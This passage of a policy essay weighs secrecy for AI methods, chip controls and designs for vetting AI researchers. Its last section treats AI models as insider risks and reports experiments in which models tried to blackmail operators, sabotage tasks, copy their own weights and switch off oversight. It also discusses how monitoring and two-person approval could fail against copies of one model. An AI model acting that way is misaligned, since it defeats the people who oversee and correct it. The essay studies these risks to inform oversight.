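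Scher's preferred measures include whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, which other fields already use. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also wants AI systems to review companies' code and report only whether it breaks the rules, which would protect trade secrets. This would work only if inspectors could be sure that a company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system.

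Another promising measure is to inspect large training runs for new methods. A secret group might discover a tenfold efficiency gain using a few hidden chips, but to build a powerful model it would probably want a large data centre, where inspectors could see the code. The draft treaty requires any cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Researchers could still use eight H100s unmonitored, so inspectors would have to catch the results later.

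Scher calls hidden data centres the hardest problem, and it would get worse if AI systems could do the research without human experts. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression. The number of people to watch would be manageable, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, but many would be academics and engineers who had never agreed to have their work devices monitored.

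### A narrower aim and the case for openness

Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI from spreading, but consider it "implausible" to protect AI secrets from a superpower. They argue doing so could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign researchers. They would instead make security good enough to stop terrorists and insiders who want to release a model for ideological reasons. A rival government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, but if an insider put the weights of a model with expert knowledge of viruses on the internet, anyone could use them from then on.

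This aim requires classifying much less research. A terrorist group could run a stolen model, but it would struggle to use a better training method without a large supply of chips and skilled engineers. The company would mainly need to guard its weights and any method that made dangerous models cheap enough for a small group to train. Its other algorithmic secrets could remain ordinary trade secrets. Leaving them unclassified would help rival states catch up, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and prefer to compete with those states in areas such as chip manufacturing.

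Supporters of open research can also argue that classification would make the country less safe. Outside scientists find mistakes in published work, and a safety technique protects more people if every developer can use it. Even the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 directed officials to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" as essential to scientific progress, and Directive 189 later applied a similar principle to federally funded research. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether a company's models are dangerous, because fewer people outside the company can examine its claims.

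This argument is most persuasive for universities and safety research, and weaker for the leading companies, which already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. If the government classified those methods, the public would lose access to little that it can read now. The companies would lose more. They could no longer choose to publish a method later, and their engineers might not be able to take it to a new employer, so the present secrecy could last much longer.

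### Chips, fissile material and a lead of a few months

Nuclear secrecy worked alongside control of plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. A government could monitor these companies' factories more easily than it could monitor researchers.

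But chips restrict AI less than fissile material restricts bombs. Companies sell chips in huge numbers for ordinary business, and customers can rent them over the internet from another country. Better methods also keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs, whereas physics limits how far a designer can reduce the plutonium in a bomb. Once someone has trained a model, others can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, but a country that knows how to build a bomb still has to produce new material for each one.

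Controls on AI therefore have to rely more on keeping methods secret, at a time when competitors are close behind. Scher estimates that methods known to the open-source community are perhaps several months behind the frontier. The short gap suggests that other developers quickly copy or reinvent what the leaders do. Secrecy might still help, because American companies still publish some research and sell access to their models, and the gap might widen if they stopped.

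The nuclear classification manual advised officials not to protect anything that a rival could work out in about a person-year. A laboratory with 250 researchers does that much work every day. By this standard, only a discovery that would take a large team months to repeat would be worth classifying, and the tenfold saving might be one. Even if it were classified, competitors would learn from the price or performance of the company's next model that a much better method existed, and would start looking for it.

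A delay of a few months could still help if defenders used it to fix software that a new model could attack, or if AI had begun to improve itself so quickly that a small lead grew into a large one. It would do less to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists. If a foreign developer matched an American model a few months later and published the weights, terrorists could download them without stealing any American secrets.

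## What vetting AI researchers would require

If Congress classified some AI methods, officials would still have to decide who could know them. The size of that task depends on how many people do AI research. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only the technical staff of frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone at AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate because few people have the skills to advance the most capable models.

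### The load on investigators

Nobody could vet tens of millions of people. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most federal background investigations. Overbaugh told Congress that it conducted 142,800 at the Top Secret level in fiscal year 2025 (*Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security*, 2026). At that rate, investigating 20 million people would take 140 years.

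Smaller groups would be more manageable to vet, and the table compares three: 500 people who can copy their company's model weights (100 at each of five companies), 8,000 technical staff at American frontier companies, and 22,000 university researchers in related fields. These numbers are assumptions, because Scher's range covers the whole world and companies don't generally publish how many employees can copy their weights. The table assumes everyone gets the investigation behind a Top Secret or Q clearance, for which DCSA (2025) charges other agencies $5,890. The costs include the agency's $990 fee for inquiries abroad for 70 percent of people, roughly the share of leading researchers in the United States who were born or educated in other countries.

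| Who is vetted | People (assumed) | Share of a year's Top Secret investigations | Cost of first investigations | Continuous vetting, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can copy weights | 500 | 0.4% | $3.3 million | $42,000 |
| All technical staff of frontier companies | 8,000 | 5.6% | $53 million | $670,000 |
| Those staff and university researchers | 30,000 | 21% | $197 million | $2.5 million |

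These sums are small beside the more than $100 billion a year that private investors put into AI. DCSA's capacity is a tighter limit. It could handle the first group easily and the second with some effort, but the third would take up a fifth of its yearly Top Secret work. Most of that work would come at the start. If a fifth of the people were replaced each year, investigators would later handle about 6,000 new cases a year for the largest group, or more if many were students.

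The table probably understates the work. A typical clearance applicant has lived mostly in the United States, while many AI researchers have studied, worked or have family abroad, so investigators would have more to check and adjudicators more to weigh. Adding 30,000 researchers to continuous vetting would increase the number of people monitored by less than 1 percent, since DCSA (2025) already monitors about 4.18 million. However, staff would have to follow up the alerts, and alerts about trips to China or foreign bank accounts would be common in this group.

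The government could reduce the load with lighter checks. A Secret-level investigation costs $455, so checking the 22,000 university researchers that way would cost about $10 million. But DCSA charges another $1,056 when a Secret-level case requires an interview, and foreign ties would often make one necessary.

DCSA may also be a poor choice for a new task. Overbaugh, who became its acting director in November 2025, told Congress that the agency had taken on so many missions that it failed at its main one. Its backlog of investigations reached 725,000 cases in 2018, was down to 290,000 in September 2024, and began growing again in 2026. The agency won't finish moving to a new computer system until the 2028 fiscal year.

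Delay would cost far more than the investigations. A defence contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. If a company kept a researcher earning $300,000 a year away from sensitive work for that long, it would pay her about $200,000 in the meantime, thirty times the price of the investigation. If all 8,000 technical staff stopped work together, their pay would come to $1.6 billion, and the companies would lose eight months of research. Any workable scheme would therefore have to let existing staff continue sensitive work before their investigations were finished.

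### Four designs

Proposals for vetting AI researchers differ over who should do it and how much of the clearance system to copy.

The most direct option is to give AI researchers full government clearances. Gekker and colleagues would combine these with facility clearances, which approve a company to hold classified information. Companies would need trained security officers to run the system. In return, they could bid for classified contracts and receive secret intelligence about threats. The main legal obstacle is that applicants must need classified information for official duties and be sponsored by a federal agency, as RAND explains. Most AI researchers work on their employer's secrets and don't meet either condition.

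Under a second design, the companies would do the vetting themselves. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out rules for a company that wants to withstand the most capable states. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse the result. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of model weights.

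Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, start from export law instead. Defence contractors and chip makers that employ foreigners use technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. An AI company could write a similar plan and vet people according to their access.

Anthropic (2025) made a narrower request, asking the White House to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals to aid collaboration" and for new channels for exchanging intelligence with the government. It wanted some of its staff to have access to government secrets, but did not propose requiring clearances for work on its own secrets. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also wants faster clearances so that key staff can receive classified warnings.

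| Design | Who decides | What they check | After hiring | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clearances | A federal agency | Finances, foreign ties, drug use, health and conduct, with interviews | Continuous vetting and a duty to report travel, contacts and arrests | A hearing, then an appeal panel |
| SL5 levels | The company | A long disclosure form for everyone, with interviews at the top two levels | New checks every 13 to 18 months and closer monitoring at higher levels | The company's own procedures and employment law |
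| Export-control plans | The company, plus the Commerce Department if a licence is necessary | Legal status and government lists for most, foreign ties for some, the clearance guidelines for a few | Records of what staff ask models and what the models answer, with continuous vetting for the most sensitive jobs | The company's own procedures and employment law |
| Faster clearances for selected staff | A federal agency | The usual clearance investigation | The usual clearance rules | The usual clearance hearing |

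An employee who fails a government investigation can take the case to a judge instead of having to argue with her employer. But a government refusal could bar her from every sensitive job in the industry, whereas a company that distrusts her can move her to a different job the same day.

### How the SL5 levels would work

Everyone covered by the SL5 Standard fills in a "Private SF-86", a form based on the government's clearance questionnaire. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use. Employees at the first two levels sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. Those at the third level must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs. At the fourth level, the company also interviews employees and their references, and employees must give notice of travel. Custodians of model weights, at the fifth level, accept further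 restrictions that continue after they leave.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, and admit that it may not be strong enough. A company can't search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has already recruited an applicant. Someone who lies on a company's form also mainly risks dismissal, whereas Gekker and colleagues point out that lying to the government during a clearance investigation may bring legal penalties as well. Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to vet people adequately.

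In addition to background checks, the standard requires two people to approve the most sensitive operations on a model. If the operation involves weights, at least one of them must be a fifth-level custodian. This protects against a spy the company failed to spot, as long as the second person is honest and pays attention.

The fifth level may have to cover far more people than the name "custodian" suggests. Researchers would develop and train models on the company's protected network, which staff could reach only from secure rooms without windows or wireless devices. Only fifth-level employees could enter these rooms without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The company would therefore have to approve many researchers at the highest level or pay other people to accompany them.

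Government vetting could also take too long. The standard's backers want a company to be able to switch to this level of security within six months of deciding that it needs to, but the average wait for a Top Secret clearance is longer than that. A company that wanted government vetting would therefore have to start long before it knew whether the measures were necessary.

It would also be hard to tell whether the vetting worked. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies report how they check people in high-risk jobs and how often staff break security rules. It treats thorough vetting and few flagged employees as evidence of low insider risk, while warning that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from foreign agents. But a company could also flag few people because its checks are weak, so an outsider would need to know how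 well the checks detect problems to interpret a low count.

### One hire under each design

Suppose a frontier AI company wants to hire an engineer from Beijing who is in the United States on a work visa. The job is to test whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon.

A researcher who has lived in China and isn't a U.S. citizen can't get a full clearance, however good her record is. Faster clearances for selected staff wouldn't help her for the same reason, but an AI company could still employ her without one. Under the SL5 Standard, the company could assess her itself. It would struggle to check her past in China, and Thiergart and colleagues have yet to decide what screening of a foreigner would be equivalent to that of an American.

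Under an export-control plan, the company would look at her "substantive contacts" with China, a test taken from the rules on arms exports. It covers regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with its agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests she might pass technology on. Even if she met this test, she might be unable to do this job, because the model could produce information that the arms export rules control, and the government's policy is to deny licences to share such information with Chinese citizens. Khawam and Schnabel would keep her out of weapons testing but let her work with the model in other ways.

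That is more precise than refusing to hire her, but it requires the company to predict which tasks will produce controlled information. This is difficult because a model generates new answers on demand. Khawam and Schnabel therefore propose that companies record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. The records would discourage misuse and help companies find and report violations.

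The contacts test may also exclude more people than its supporters intend. An engineer who calls her parents in Beijing every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. If a company applied the test literally, almost no Chinese employees would pass. If it made allowances for families, it would have to make the same difficult judgements as a clearance adjudicator.

Export law also gives a company no reason to vet Americans, because a deemed export requires a foreign recipient. A company that wants to stop spies in general should probably extend its plan to everyone, since four of the five known wartime atom spies were born in the United States.

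### Citizenship and the supply of researchers

Excluding foreigners would harm AI companies much more than it harms a weapons laboratory. Khawam and Schnabel cite a count of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest. In that count, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72 percent now work at American institutions.

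These figures don't show how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. Some of the researchers have become American citizens, and people who publish at conferences may differ from company staff, whose nationalities frontier companies don't disclose. Still, the rule would probably remove a large part of the workforce, and China is the main alternative employer. The Chinese government recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, and has also approached leading scientists with no ties to China. A strict American rule could therefore lead researchers to take their expertise to China, which the rule was meant to prevent.

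Supporters of a strict rule can reply, as the Republican senators did about the national laboratories, that vetting can't rule out later coercion by Beijing. This argument is strongest for the few jobs in which one person could copy a whole model, and weaker for the thousands of others, where companies can limit what employees can take.

Export licences would let companies employ some of the people whom clearances would exclude, but they work least well for Chinese citizens, the largest group. Chinese citizens have no exception like the one for citizens of partner countries, so a company would need a separate licence for each one who does controlled work. Khawam and Schnabel accept this burden because they expect a good plan to limit it to a few jobs. That depends on the government controlling only particular information. If it controlled access to whole models, as the Commerce Department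 briefly did in June 2026, nearly every technical job could require a licence.

### California's rules on background reports

Several leading AI companies are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act gives job applicants rights that can conflict with security checks. An employer that buys an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy.

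An ordinary applicant can use the copy to correct mistakes, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone with the same name, but a spy could use it to learn what the company suspects. Khawam and Schnabel quote Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the job candidate. He also said the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

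Khawam and Schnabel suggest two remedies. The government could keep sensitive findings to itself and send the company only a recommendation, or Congress could override the California procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Nevo also thinks screening may need exemptions from employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, as a precedent.

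Either remedy would remove a safeguard from the people most likely to need it. A researcher with a common Chinese name could lose a job because someone confused her with another person, and never learn why. If Congress takes away the right to a copy, it could replace that right with some of the protections clearance applicants have, such as a summary of the concerns and a hearing before someone independent of the company. None of the private designs includes these protections, which would make vetting slower and more expensive.

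State law may also restrict how companies monitor staff after hiring. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how closely companies can do this in California, which has a broad privacy law, or in Illinois, which has a law on biometric data. A company that relied on monitoring to make up for weak background checks could face limits on both in the same state.

### Recruits who refuse and students who move on

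In a full clearance investigation, AI researchers would have to answer questions about debts, mental health treatment and even cannabis use that is legal in California. Higher levels of the SL5 Standard add requirements to report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, which burden researchers with family abroad much more than those who rarely leave the country. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules can slow research and make a company less attractive to the best candidates.

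The usual reply is to reserve the heaviest checks for the few people with the most dangerous access. Nobody has good evidence of how many AI researchers would then refuse vetting. High pay might persuade many to accept it, but the most sought-after researchers can most easily go elsewhere. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to have considered vetting useful but secondary. Their scores placed enhanced background checks tenth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

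Vetting would be even harder at universities. A company knows who its employees are and which files they can access, but a university laboratory has doctoral students, visiting scholars and collaborators who may stay only for a summer. A visitor could leave before investigators finished the background check. Most university AI research is also published, so vetting researchers would protect little unless the government restricted publication too.

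A more practical rule would leave campuses alone and vet students and visiting scholars only when they take a company job or internship with sensitive access. It would miss a student who discovers an important method on eight chips at the university. To control that student, the government would have to make it illegal to do the research without permission. Scher guesses that if an international agreement banned such work, frontier research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If fear of prosecution deterred that many people, most would be researchers who meant no harm. Supporters of a ban may want that, but it would badly hurt a country that was vetting its researchers so that they could keep working.

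### Whistleblowers

Vetting could also give a company or the government a pretext for removing an employee who exposes a danger. The risk is greatest if the same security team investigates leaks and decides who keeps access.

Scher wants secure, anonymous channels for people who know of secret projects that break an international ban. Other possible protections include asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rules against retaliation. Scher also cites a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told every employee to report activities outside the agency's charter. A secret organisation can therefore require its staff to report abuses, although Schlesinger's order concerned internal reports.

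A vetting law for AI could similarly name officials who may receive confidential information, such as a regulator or a congressional committee. It could also forbid anyone to count a report to these officials against an employee's clearance. This would protect a researcher who tells a regulator that a safety test failed, but the company could still dismiss one who posts a training method online. However, a company could claim that it removed a researcher who made such a report for an unrelated security breach, and the researcher would need access to the company's records to show otherwise.

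### Researchers who already know the secrets

Physicists at weapons laboratories learn secrets only after officials have cleared them, while many AI researchers would be vetted years after learning their companies' secrets. If a researcher failed, the company could end her access to new work, but she would still remember the methods she had used, and she would have a grievance and need another job.

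A researcher who leaves could take what she knows to a startup, a university or a foreign company. The SL5 Standard restricts only fifth-level employees after they leave, and a private agreement is a weak defence against a former employee who has moved to a country whose courts won't enforce it. A government could make disclosure a crime, but it would first have to define which of the things she knows are secret.

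If only some companies vetted their staff, people who disliked the process could move to a competitor. Nevo describes a similar problem with security in general: a company that spends heavily on it when its rivals don't falls behind them. A single rule for all the American frontier companies would remove that disadvantage. The rule would still leave out smaller firms, and extending it to them would raise the workload towards the top of Scher's range.

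These difficulties are a reason to start vetting with new hires and people about to receive more sensitive access. Companies could then decide whether to trust most people before sharing further secrets with them, and could move an existing employee who failed vetting to less sensitive work instead of dismissing her. But a spy already in a sensitive job would be among the last to be thoroughly checked.

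### When AI systems do the research

All four designs would check people, but AI systems may soon do much of the researchers' work. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 Standard largely for a company that has nearly automated its research. They cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

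Automation could make vetting easier. If AI systems invented and tested most new methods, fewer employees would need to know how those methods worked, and the number to vet might fall from thousands towards the 500 in the table. But vetting each of them would matter more. Anyone who copied the models' weights would also have the systems that did the research, and an employee with permission to instruct the models could ask them for methods that no colleague had told him about. A record of his questions would probably reveal more than a background check done years earlier.

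AI systems could also be insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that the government defines insider risk as someone with authorised access damaging national security, intentionally or not. AI models now have such access. The Defense Department runs them on classified networks, and its staff can create AI agents that work with its most sensitive unclassified data. Yet most federal insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models.

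In experiments, models have tried to blackmail the people running them, sabotage tasks, copy their own weights and switch off oversight. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it doesn't prove that models will behave the same way in ordinary use, but they also cite occasional incidents there. They propose adapting the clearance system to AI. Officials would test each model in situations like those it would face in its intended job, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions. They would also decide in advance what conduct should lead to a model losing access, much as the adjudicative guidelines do for people.

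Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risks from AI and human insiders "functionally indistinguishable". An AI model has no debts, relatives or employment history, so most of what investigators look for in a person has no equivalent. But officials can test a model with thousands of staged temptations, which they could not do with a physicist. They can also record everything it does, and Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people.

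AI models are harder to control than human researchers for two reasons. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a flaw in one copy is likely to be in all of them, whereas one employee's disloyalty is little evidence that others are disloyal. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action is therefore less effective if the second "person" is another copy of the same model. AI systems are also easy to copy and, according to Scher, much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on a home computer.

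People would still have to choose the tests, read the alerts and decide when to shut a model down. Khawam and Schnabel put anyone who could disable a model's safeguards in the group that needs the closest vetting. The staff who monitor AI insiders would belong in that group too, because one of them could let a dangerous model escape without touching its weights.
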